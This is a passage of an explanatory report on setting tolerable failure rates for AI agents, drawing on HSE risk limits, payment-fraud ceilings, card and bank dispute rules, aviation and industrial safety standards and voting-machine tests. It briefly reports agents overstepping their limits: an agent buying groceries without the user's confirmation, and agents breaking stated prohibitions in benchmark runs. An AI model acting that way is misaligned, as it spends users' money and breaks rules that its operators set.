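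An operator can still use expected cost for ordinary failures and set a separate limit for the worst ones. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure the costs and benefits of agents, describes a method called CCPO that does this. CCPO looks for the cheapest configuration that meets a reliability threshold and keeps catastrophic failures below a fixed bound, so it can reject a configuration that has excellent average results but exceeds that bound.

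### The tolerability of risk

HSE's framework for setting such limits originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. The framework divides risks into three regions. HSE normally rules out activities in the *unacceptable* region whatever their benefits. In the *broadly acceptable* region, it usually asks for no further action unless a reasonable precaution is available. Between them is the *tolerable* region, where people accept a risk for the sake of a benefit, provided the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (*ALARP*).

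The numerical boundaries apply only to the risk of death:

| Boundary | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for a worker | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for a member of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for either | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Intolerable for an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Above 1 in 5,000 |

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In British construction, for example, the fatality rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. A low average risk does not rule out action. The public's annual risk of being killed by gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were endangering tenants by avoiding cheap safety checks.

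A target can be worked out mainly with the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, which comes from the 1949 court case *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies a precaution only if its benefits outweigh its costs, whereas under ALARP a company must take the precaution unless the cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

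HSE has no formula for deciding when a safeguard's costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits. Its nuclear specialists start from rules of thumb, under which costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, up to twice for low risks to the public and up to ten times for high ones. Suppose the retailer used the factor of three, and a new safeguard costing $100,000 a year would prevent one $50,000 leak a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the retailer would reject the safeguard. Under this rule, it would have to buy the safeguard because the cost is below the limit of $150,000 a year.

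The HSE limits apply to one person over a year, so to get a failure rate per action, an operator has to divide them by the number of times the agent deals with that person that year. If an agent renewed a patient's prescription once a month, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow a fatal error in no more than 1 in 120,000 renewals, assuming that the patient faced no other risk from the agent.

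None of HSE's numbers apply to a retailer's refunds or data leaks, but the retailer could set its own upper and lower limits in the same way. It could decide to suspend the agent if it expected more than one leak a year, or 1 in 3.65 million interactions, and to stop looking for further precautions once it expected fewer than one a century. Between those limits, it would adopt every precaution whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Even the upper limit is about seven times stricter than the target of 1 in 500,000 from the shared budget.

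The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to choose the limits. HSE based its criterion for accidents with 50 deaths on the industrial installations at Canvey Island. Ministers had judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. There is no comparable judgement for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI require public deliberation and that companies should not certify their own, but finds that no major jurisdiction has begun this work. HSE still uses its framework. In June 2025, it was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

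### Should an agent have to match a person?

Staff make mistakes too, and including them changes the break-even rule. If staff fail at rate *h*, automation pays as long as

*p* < *h* + *b*/*L*

Suppose the retailer's staff issue a wrong refund in 1% of interactions and leak data in 1 in a million. The $5 saved on each interaction would cover the agent's extra failures up to a wrong-refund rate of 6%, six times the human rate, or a leak rate of about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times the human rate. At rates between the human ones and these limits, the retailer would save money but its customers would be worse off.

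Requiring the agent to do at least as well as a person avoids this result. If the agent matches staff in each severity class, customers face no more failures on average than before. Reed and colleagues leave open what standard AI decisions should meet, but say that where a rule specifies an outcome, the test is the same for an AI as for a person. Where the rule does not, regulators have relied on people's ability to recognise competence in one another, so there may be no precise standard to apply to an agent.

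The human error rate is often unknown, though, and people can define it in ways that favour the agent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers increasingly judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, but that they choose different baselines, and human performance is only one of them. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) questions the informal assumption that people get a task right 95% of the time, because this figure ignores their ability to recover from errors, which can be as successful as the original attempt. If people failed 5% of the time but corrected 95% of those failures, only 0.25% would remain. An agent that failed 5% of the time and never corrected itself would leave 20 times as many.

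There are good reasons to demand more of an agent than of a person. Reed and colleagues consider agents less predictable than employees because agents make decisions differently and cannot reliably explain them. Copies of one agent can also fail at the same time, so the agent's worst days could be far worse than those of staff even if their average failure rates were equal. Under the ALARP test, matching a person's failure rate would not be enough if a cheap safeguard could reduce the risk further.

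But requiring the agent to match or beat people on every kind of failure would be wasteful. If the agent issued wrong refunds in 2% of interactions and staff did so in 1%, the extra errors would cost $1 per interaction, while using the agent would save $5. As long as the retailer reimburses anyone who loses money, banning the agent would probably benefit no one. The requirement is much easier to justify for leaks, because customers bear losses that the retailer may never have to repay.

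A lower standard can also make sense if someone reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy, and note that coding assistants spread widely despite being unreliable. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working without supervision.

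Suppose it costs the retailer $1 to have a person review each proposed refund. When the reviewer catches an error, a person does the job and the retailer loses the $5 saving. When the reviewer misses one, it loses $100. Assuming again that staff make no mistakes when they do the job themselves, the highest error rate at which the agent still pays for itself depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer misses:

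| Errors the reviewer misses | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| No review | 5% |

Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI's suggestions may stop judging for themselves and approve everything. A reviewer who did that would lower the break-even rate to 4%, because the retailer would pay for the review and get nothing for it.

An agent can also check a person's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that because human operators get tired and lose attention, an agent should be judged by how much safer it makes the whole system. If an agent caught 70% of the wrong refunds that staff were about to issue, the rate of wrong refunds would fall from 1% to 0.3%. An agent that misses 30% of errors could be well worth having as a second check, provided that staff did not become careless because of it.

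## What error rates do payment systems and fraud detection tolerate?

Payment networks and regulators already set limits on how often money may move wrongly. These limits range from 0.005% of the value of some bank transfers to 15% of the number of bank debits. Before using one of these limits, an operator of AI agents needs to know its denominator, what happens to a company that exceeds it, and who pays for the errors.

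### Skipping a check in return for a low fraud rate

When a customer in the EU pays online, the payment provider, usually a bank, normally has to apply *strong customer authentication*. The customer proves their identity with at least two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. This is a nuisance for honest customers, so a provider may skip the check on low-risk payments if its fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets these ceilings:

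| Largest payment | Fraud ceiling for cards | Fraud ceiling for credit transfers | Card ceiling × largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |

A provider may skip the check on a payment if its measured fraud rate is low enough, and the rate must be lower for larger payments. The break-even rule for automation, *p* < *b*/*L*, works similarly. If skipping a check is worth the same for every payment, the acceptable failure rate should halve whenever the stake doubles. Between €100 and €250, the fraud-rate ceiling for card payments falls slightly less than this rule implies, so the expected loss on the largest exempt payment stays at about 13 to 15 cents. Between €250 and €500, the ceiling falls much more steeply. Above €500, providers can't use this exemption, however low their fraud rate.

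Under Article 19 of the regulation, a provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Unauthorised or fraudulent payments count even if the provider later recovers the money. Auditors check the figures, and supervisors can require the provider to disclose how it calculated them.

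Article 18, *Transaction risk analysis*, requires a real-time check of each payment, even if the provider has a good record. The provider can't use the exemption for a payment if the check finds abnormal spending, unusual information about the device, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal payer location or a high-risk payee location.

The European Banking Authority's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* bars providers from calculating a separate fraud rate for each band of payment sizes, which some had wanted to do. The authority, which drafts the EU's technical standards for payments, gives the example of a provider with a fraud rate of 0.10% across all its remote card payments. That provider can skip the check only for payments up to €100, even if its fraud rate on €200 payments is very low.

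A provider whose fraud rate stays above a ceiling loses the exemption for payments of that size and has to resume authenticating those customers. The penalty is mild because the provider can keep taking payments. If an unauthorised payment gets through without authentication, the customer's provider normally has to refund it.

The calculation combines payments that went through authentication with payments that skipped it, a weakness that would matter a great deal for agents. Suppose a provider authenticates 90% of its card payments by value, with 0.02% fraud, and exempts the other 10%, with 0.8% fraud. Its overall rate is 0.098%, which is under the 0.13% ceiling, even though the rate on exempt payments is about six times the ceiling. An operator who copied the scheme should measure the failure rate on the actions that nobody reviews.

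At the retailer, 0.15% of the money the agent moves is improper. (The retailer's figures are illustrative throughout.) If we treat dollars as euros, this rate is just above the loosest ceiling for card payments, so a person would have to approve every refund. If the rate fell to 0.05%, the agent could pay refunds of up to $250 without approval, and a person would approve the larger ones.

The EU is replacing the law behind these ceilings. The agreed text of the new Payment Services Regulation, published by the Council of the EU (2026), keeps the exemption for low-risk payments but specifies no fraud rates. It requires the European Banking Authority to draft new standards within a year of the regulation's entry into force, including rules for calculating fraud rates and dividing them between the two providers in a payment. The authority must also consider whether the payer is a consumer.

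None of this is law yet. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0. A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on December 1, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives December 14 as the date of the final vote. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. Most of it will therefore apply from October 2028 at the earliest. The ceilings in the table still apply, and nobody knows yet what will replace them.

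### Limits on merchants and their banks

Card networks set limits of their own. Visa monitors merchants and *acquirers*, the banks or companies that process card payments for merchants. Each month it calculates a ratio for payments made without the physical card:

(fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

Unlike the EU rate, this is a count that ignores the size of each payment. It also includes ordinary disputes, such as complaints that goods never arrived. A payment that the bank reports as fraud and the customer also disputes can be counted twice in the numerator.

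Since April 1, 2026, Visa has flagged merchants in the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region at a ratio of 1.5%, down from 2.2%. The limit is also 1.5% in Latin America and the Caribbean, but still 2.2% in central and eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa. An acquirer is "Above Standard" at 0.5% and "Excessive" at 0.7%. Visa requires companies above the limits to put risk controls in place.

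An acquirer has a stricter limit than a merchant because it can balance bad merchants against good ones. If merchants at 1.5% account for a fifth of an acquirer's payments, the others must average less than 0.25% for the acquirer to stay below 0.5%. This gives the acquirer a reason to police its merchants. Visa applies the merchant limit only where the acquirer's own ratio is acceptable. A company running many agents could likewise set a looser limit for each kind of task and a tighter one for all tasks combined.

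Most small merchants fall outside Visa's rule. In most regions, Visa flags a merchant only if it also has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month, so a merchant with a ratio of 1.5% would need 100,000 payments to be flagged. One with 10,000 payments could have a ratio of 14% without being flagged. The minimum makes sense for a network that wants to limit total damage and avoid reacting to noise, but it does little to protect a small merchant's customers.

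Merchants can also improve the ratio without preventing any mistakes. Visa generally leaves out disputes that are settled before they become formal, so a merchant that quickly refunds unhappy customers will have a better ratio than one that argues. That is probably a good incentive, but it means the ratio measures unresolved complaints rather than errors.

In the United States, Nacha writes the rules for the ACH network, which moves money directly between bank accounts. A business with a customer's permission can use it to take a monthly bill from their account. The customer's bank can return a debit, and Nacha has three limits on how often this may happen:

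| Type of return | Limit | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised debit | 0.5% | The business's bank must bring the rate down |
| Administrative, such as a closed account or wrong number | 3% | Nacha opens an inquiry |
| All returns, including insufficient funds and stopped payments | 15% | Nacha opens an inquiry |

The limits differ because they cover different kinds of error. Taking money without permission violates a rule, while trying to debit a closed account is a failed task that takes nothing from anyone. Nacha's limit for the second kind is six times as high, and when it is exceeded, Nacha asks questions before requiring a change.

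Nacha's *Improving ACH Network Quality* describes what happens when a business appears to exceed the 0.5% limit. Nacha contacts the bank that sends the business's debits. The bank can dispute the figure or submit a plan to get below 0.5% within 30 days, after which Nacha monitors the rate for another 180 days. If the plan fails, a panel of industry peers sets a fine. The sending bank also owes the customer's bank a fee for every unauthorised debit, even when the business is below the limit. When Nacha proposed the fee, it expected it to be between $3.50 and $5.50.

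Nacha lets banks calculate the rate in two ways. They can divide the last 60 days' returns by the debits sent in the same period, or by the debits in the original files from which those returns came. The first method gives a lower rate for a fast-growing business, because it divides returns from an earlier, smaller volume of debits by today's larger volume. An operator rapidly expanding an agent's use would likewise get a lower complaint rate by dividing recent complaints by the number of recent actions.

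### Most companies are far below the limits

The error rates that payment systems consider normal are lower than these limits. When Nacha cut the limit for unauthorised debits from 1% to 0.5% in 2015, the Atlanta Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, noted that the average rate across the network had been 0.03% in 2013. The new limit was still more than 16 times that average. Nacha describes the rule as aimed at "outlier" businesses.

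The retailer's improper refunds, at 0.4% of interactions, are below Nacha's 0.5% limit but 13 times the 2013 average. An operator who cites the limit to justify this rate can claim only that a payment network wouldn't yet have intervened. The comparison is also loose, because Nacha's limit applies to debits rather than interactions.

Fraud in Europe is rarer still when measured by value. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts it at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area in 2024. The card ceiling for payments up to €100 is 65 times as high, but this ratio exaggerates the difference. Losses of €4.2 billion imply total payments of roughly €200 trillion, and large transfers between businesses presumably make up much of that sum and lower the average fraud rate.

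The fraud rate was stable, but losses had been €3.5 billion a year earlier. Fraud varied widely by type of payment. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. The authorities take this as evidence that strong authentication works, which is likely, although payments abroad may also be riskier for other reasons.

### Good payments refused

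Fraud detection can let a fraudulent payment through or refuse a good one, which the industry calls a *false decline*. Lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more fraud but also causes more false declines. Because fraud is rare, most refused payments can be good even when the detector is fairly accurate, just as most alarms about rare violations can be false.

None of the limits above includes false declines, which are good payments refused. EU providers calculate fraud as a share of payments, Visa counts fraud and disputes, and Nacha counts returned debits, so a company can get below any of these limits by refusing more customers. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank compile their statistics from fraud reports, so they don't give a false decline rate either. The published fraud rates therefore make the service look better than it is for customers.

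The omission can matter a lot. Suppose the retailer uses a filter that stops 80% of the agent's 40 improper refunds but also blocks 1% of the 9,960 good interactions. It would stop 32 improper refunds and block about 100 good interactions.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds a day | 40 | 8 |
| Improper refunds as a share of interactions | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Good interactions blocked a day | 0 | 100 |

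The filter cuts the improper refund rate by four-fifths whatever happens to the 100 blocked customers. If each improper refund costs $100 in money and staff time, the filter saves $3,200 a day, so it pays for itself only if a wrongly blocked customer costs less than $32 on average. It would still save money if each of them were passed to a member of staff for $5. But if one in five left, and a lost customer was worth $200, the filter would lose money.

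In the new Payment Services Regulation, EU lawmakers tried to balance the risk of missed fraud against the risk of false alarms. A provider that fails to monitor a payment for fraud must bear the payer's loss, and the provider has to prove that it did the monitoring. If the recipient's bank has objective reasons to suspect fraud and holds back the money, it may return the money to the payer's bank. In certain cases it *must* do so, but only if the evidence is "strong, consistent and undisputed" and there's no plausible innocent explanation. The Council of the EU says the higher standard is meant to prevent "excessive de-risking", in which banks drop customers to be safe.

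Banks will also have to share data about suspected fraud, but they may not close an account solely because another bank reported its owner. For instant transfers, the recipient's bank must report a refusal within ten seconds and the payer's bank must then restore the account immediately, which also limits the harm from a wrong refusal. The retailer could follow this approach by letting its filter pause a refund on modest suspicion but requiring much stronger evidence to reject one.

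AI agents are themselves likely to face false declines. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, describes how this can happen with 3-D Secure, a protocol commonly used for online card payments. Under this protocol, the card issuer examines up to 150 pieces of data about the device and the customer's behaviour. An agent connects from a data centre and doesn't type or touch a screen, so the issuer's software flags the payment as suspicious and requires proof that a person is present, such as a code sent by text message. The agent can't supply this proof, and the payment times out even if the cardholder wanted the purchase.

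EU providers face a related problem, because an agent's connection could count as "unusual information" about a device, which rules out the exemption even when the provider's fraud rate is low. One solution is to authenticate the person instead of the agent. In Visa's European trial of agent payments, every transaction used a passkey, a digital credential that linked the payment to a verified user and their explicit instruction.

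### What makes these rates bearable

Card and bank payment systems can tolerate a fair number of errors, partly because payments can be reversed. A cardholder can dispute a charge and get the money back through a *chargeback*, and a bank can return an unauthorised debit. Reversing a payment does not necessarily undo all its effects, since a merchant that has already shipped the goods may lose both the goods and the payment.

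Liability rules then determine who bears the loss, and they usually protect a customer who never approved the payment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a judgment of October 15, 2026 about a Polish bank customer who was selling something online. A fraudster posing as a buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the fraudster took about €700. The bank refused to refund her, saying she had been grossly negligent.

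The court held that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day. The only exception is a reasonable suspicion that the customer committed fraud, which the bank must report to the authorities. The bank can later try to recover the money from her, but it has to prove she was grossly negligent. The new regulation would let a bank investigate for up to 15 business days before deciding whether to refund the customer, if it has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence.

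Caps limit the remaining damage. Under the new regulation, a customer who has been neither fraudulent nor grossly negligent will be liable for no more than €50 of an unauthorised payment. Customers will also be able to set a maximum amount per payment or per period. If they raise a limit by phone or in an app, the change will take effect only after a delay, four hours by default. According to The Portugal Brief, the delay means that a fraudster who talks someone into raising the limit can't empty the account at once.

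The protection is much weaker when the customer approved the payment. In 2024, credit transfer fraud caused losses of €2.2 billion in the European Economic Area, and customers bore about 85% of them. The European Banking Authority attributes this mainly to scams in which the customer makes the transfer. The new regulation will require refunds if the fraudster posed as the customer's own bank, but not if the fraudster posed as a relative, a courier or the police. The Council rejected refunds for every fraud because it considered them too expensive and likely to make customers careless.

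The UK has gone further for people tricked into paying a fraudster, making the sending and receiving providers share liability equally, up to £85,000 per claim. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, warns that a similar rule for AI agents could expose providers to large total losses because agents can approve many payments quickly.

All these arrangements also depend on somebody noticing the error. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar charge has every reason to complain, and the complaint both starts the reversal and enters the fraud statistics. Many of an agent's mistakes have no such victim:

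| | Unauthorised card payment | Late refund by the retailer's agent | Customer record leaked by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to report it? | The cardholder | Nobody, since the customer gains | Perhaps nobody until someone misuses the data |
| Can it be undone? | Usually | Only if the customer gives the money back | No |
| Who bears the loss? | A bank or the merchant, under existing rules | The retailer | The customer, and the retailer in part |
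| What limits the loss? | The amount of the payment | The amount of the refund, if the agent pays it once | Nothing built in |

The late refund is closest to a card payment, so a limit borrowed from payments is a reasonable starting point for it. But the retailer would find almost none of its 40 improper refunds by counting only complaints, so it has to check a sample of refunds itself. Card fraud rates give no guidance for the leaked record, because the leak has none of the features that make those rates tolerable.

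An agent can also lose the usual protections by choosing a different way to pay. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay websites in *stablecoins*, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Payments settle instantly, and the protocol has no chargebacks. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse a transfer, but generally only at the request of a court or the police. An operator that lets an agent pay this way should require a lower failure rate than for cards, or keep the amounts very small.

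### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Payment rules mostly assume that a customer either approved a payment or didn't. An agent creates a middle case, in which the customer approved a purchase but not the one the agent made. FBT Gibbons gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price.

Under Regulation E, the US rules on electronic transfers, the customer would probably lose. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Credit cards come under a different law. An agent's purchase arguably counts as authorised under that law too, but the cardholder can dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The buyer of the filter would therefore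 have a better chance with a credit card than with a debit card.

Ashurst notes that in the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. It isn't clear how this applies to a general instruction given to an agent days earlier. The new Payment Services Regulation may help customers a little, because under it a record of successful authentication does not by itself necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. A bank might therefore need more than an agent's valid credentials to refuse a refund, but the provision wasn't written specifically for agents.

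The UK government is considering whether to change the law on payments by AI agents, and Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* describes a July 2026 consultation on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has pointed to the traditional principle that people are responsible for what their agents do as long as the agents stay within their remit. According to a comment quoted by Pinsent Masons, the practical difficulty is first working out whether the AI system exceeded its authority.

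The card networks have moved faster, but mainly on identifying agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa published a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026. Visa's rules now require identity verification and a special payment token for these transactions. Mastercard's public transaction rules do not mention agents, so lawyers have to reason from rules written for stored cards.

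For fraud, the existing rules work reasonably well. Suresh explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the card issuer generally carries the fraud risk if an agent authenticates properly and uses a valid token, and the cardholder keeps the right to a chargeback. Suresh leads this area at the payment processor Worldpay, which has an interest in protecting merchants. Nobody has settled who pays if the agent misunderstood the request. *Who Pays to Unwind It*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, reads Visa's rules as making cardholders responsible for what their agents do, and adds that there is no dispute category for an agent that got the request wrong.

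American Express has made the clearest promise to cover such mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported that on April 14 the company announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents. But American Express' *The next generation of commerce* says that the protection will come "in the future" and will apply only to eligible customers who authorised a registered agent, and only if that agent sent the company an authenticated record of what they wanted. Suresh points out that the protection covers the cardholder but doesn't resolve how much the merchant might lose.

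That record of the customer's wishes is becoming central to all these schemes. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a system that stores the cardholder's identity, their specific instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant, so that everyone can consult the same evidence in a dispute. Without it, a merchant can't easily rebut a customer who falsely blames an agent for a purchase they regret. Some new protocols also enforce the instructions before a payment goes through. Visa's rejects a payment that exceeds the customer's limits, and one from Stripe and OpenAI issues a token that works only for a particular merchant and total. For an operator trying to lower its failure rate, these controls are more useful than a refund, but they can't stop an agent from buying the wrong item at an acceptable price.

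OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without his confirmation. If he had given the agent a debit card, US law would probably have presumed that he authorised the payment. A signed record of his instruction would have shown that he asked only for a search, but it would not have determined whether the shop, the card issuer or OpenAI should pay him back.

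## What do other automated systems tolerate?

Payment networks can accept a fair number of errors because someone usually notices a wrong payment and can reverse it. Nobody can reverse a plane crash, and a miscounted vote may never come to light. The limits in those fields are far stricter, but an operator of AI agents can learn more from how regulators arrived at them than from the numbers. Other fields cap the damage instead of the failure rate, compare the machine with a person, or have no effective limit. (The retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

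### Aircraft systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts the failures of an airliner's systems into five classes by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, gives these upper limits:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
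| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Starting from minor failures, each more severe class has a limit 100 times stricter than the one before. Allowing every class the same total expected harm would give this spacing if a failure in each class did 100 times as much harm as one in the class before. The limits are orders of magnitude, so the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic failure, or twice the limit for a major one.

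The figure of 1 in a billion comes from dividing up a budget. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of these, so the systems' share should be below 1 in 10 million. Checking every hazard against that total proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

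(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the allowance for the whole aircraft is 100 times larger. Rabanser and colleagues leave this out when they describe the FAA's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At the whole-aircraft rate of one per 10 million flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would have one catastrophic accident about every three years. The FAA says its numbers are not goals or expectations for accident rates.

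An operator could use the same method. The retailer's target for data leaks was 1 in 500,000 interactions. If its agent could leak data in ten different ways, such as emailing the wrong customer or exporting a file, each would get a limit of 1 in 5 million. But the number of ways to fail is hard to establish. The British regulators assumed their figure of 100, and an agent that can write its own commands may have more ways to leak data than anyone can list. Removing tools the agent doesn't need would shorten the list and make the calculation more believable.

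The FAA also requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer has to show that a catastrophe would require several failures together, and that they would not all happen for the same reason. For the retailer, this would mean that one bad decision by the agent could never delete the whole customer database, and that a second copy of the same model wouldn't count as an independent safeguard.

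Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where practical and to keep the rest short-lived. One acceptable way is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could go unnoticed at or below 1 in 1,000. If the retailer's identity check silently stopped working once every 1,000 days on average, the retailer would have to test it at least once a day to meet that limit.

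Manufacturers should usually assume that an aircraft will encounter the difficult conditions it was designed for, such as landing in very poor visibility. They can't normally lower the estimated risk by multiplying it by the small chance of bad weather, although the FAA lists accepted probabilities for some conditions. By the same reasoning, the retailer should judge its agent by the 5% failure rate on requests for refunds to other cards, not by the 0.1% rate across all interactions.

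The probability limits fit AI agents poorly in one important respect, because they cover hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as parts that fail at a known rate. For design mistakes, the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. Manufacturers can instead rely on *development assurance*, a disciplined process of writing, checking and verifying requirements that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm increases. The FAA also considers it infeasible to put numbers on pilots' errors. An agent misreading a policy is more like a design mistake or a pilot's error than a worn-out pump, so development assurance is probably a better model for operators than the billion-hour figure alone.

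### Industrial safeguards

A chemical plant may have an automatic system that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 grades such safeguards by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. It has two scales. One gives the chance that the safeguard fails when needed, and applies if this happens no more than once a year. The other gives the rate of dangerous failures per hour, for safeguards needed more often or continuously. PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs, which both make industrial electronics, publish the ranges:

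| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Rabanser and colleagues say SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but they don't say whether that is per demand or per hour. The upper limit for SIL 4 is actually 1 in 10,000 per demand or 1 in 100 million per hour. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is at the strict end of SIL 4 if it is per demand, but at the loose end of SIL 1 if it is per hour.

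There are two scales because the safeguards fail in different ways. A valve that sits idle for years may get stuck, so the relevant measure is the chance that it is stuck when it is needed. Testing the valve more often reduces that chance without making it any sturdier. If a safeguard is in constant use, a dangerous failure soon causes harm, so how often it breaks matters more.

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains how to work out the per-demand target:

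average probability of failure on demand = *h* / *d*

Here *h* is the tolerable rate of the harmful event and *d* is how often the safeguard is needed. Suppose a tank reaches a dangerous pressure once every five years, and the tolerable rate of rupture is once every 10,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which is within the SIL 3 range.

The retailer can use the same formula for late refunds. If it receives 400 requests a day and tolerates 4 improper refunds a day, the agent may wrongly approve 1% of requests. It now wrongly approves 10%. If a sale tripled the number of requests, the limit would fall to a third of a percent. IEC 61508 would treat 400 requests a day as high demand, but the agent makes a separate decision each time, so a rate per request still makes sense.

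For safeguards rated by failures per hour, Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* says engineers add up the failure rates of every part in the chain and compare the total with the limit. A sensor with 20 dangerous failures per billion hours, a controller with 10 and a valve with 50 add up to 80, which is within the SIL 3 limit of 100. An operator does the same when dividing a failure budget among an agent's steps.

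By this standard, agents are weak safeguards against their own mistakes. In CRM-Agent-Bench, agents broke a prohibition in 8.8% of the runs that contained one. If we treat each run as a demand, that is close to the highest failure rate SIL 1 allows. Small models that broke a rule in most runs would not qualify for any level. This comparison favors the agents, because a safeguard must also meet requirements for its design and testing.

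### Voting machines

A vote-counting machine repeatedly decides whether a voter has marked a particular spot on a ballot. US standards limit its error rate per *ballot position*, meaning each place where a voter could mark a choice, so the limit is per action. *Voting System Standards* (2001), a draft written for the Federal Election Commission, sets a desired error rate of 1 in 10 million and a maximum acceptable rate of 1 in 500,000. According to the draft, a machine that meets the maximum is more than accurate enough to identify the right winner in almost every election.

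The two figures make a practical test possible. The laboratory keeps feeding in marks with known answers until the results clearly favour one rate over the other. The method, called a *sequential probability ratio test*, keeps a running score. With *p*₀ as the desired rate and *p*₁ as the maximum:

- Each correct reading lowers the score by about *p*₁ − *p*₀, or 0.0000019.
- Each error raises it by about ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) = ln 20, or 3.00.
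- The machine passes when the score falls to ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, and fails when it rises to +2.94.

The 0.05 is the accepted risk of wrongly passing a machine, and also of wrongly failing one. At that risk, a machine passes if it reads 1,549,703 positions without an error. It fails if it makes an error before correctly reading 26,997 positions, because an error that early is almost 20 times as likely from a machine at the maximum rate as from one at the desired rate. If the first error comes later, the machine must reach 3,126,404 positions without a second error to pass.

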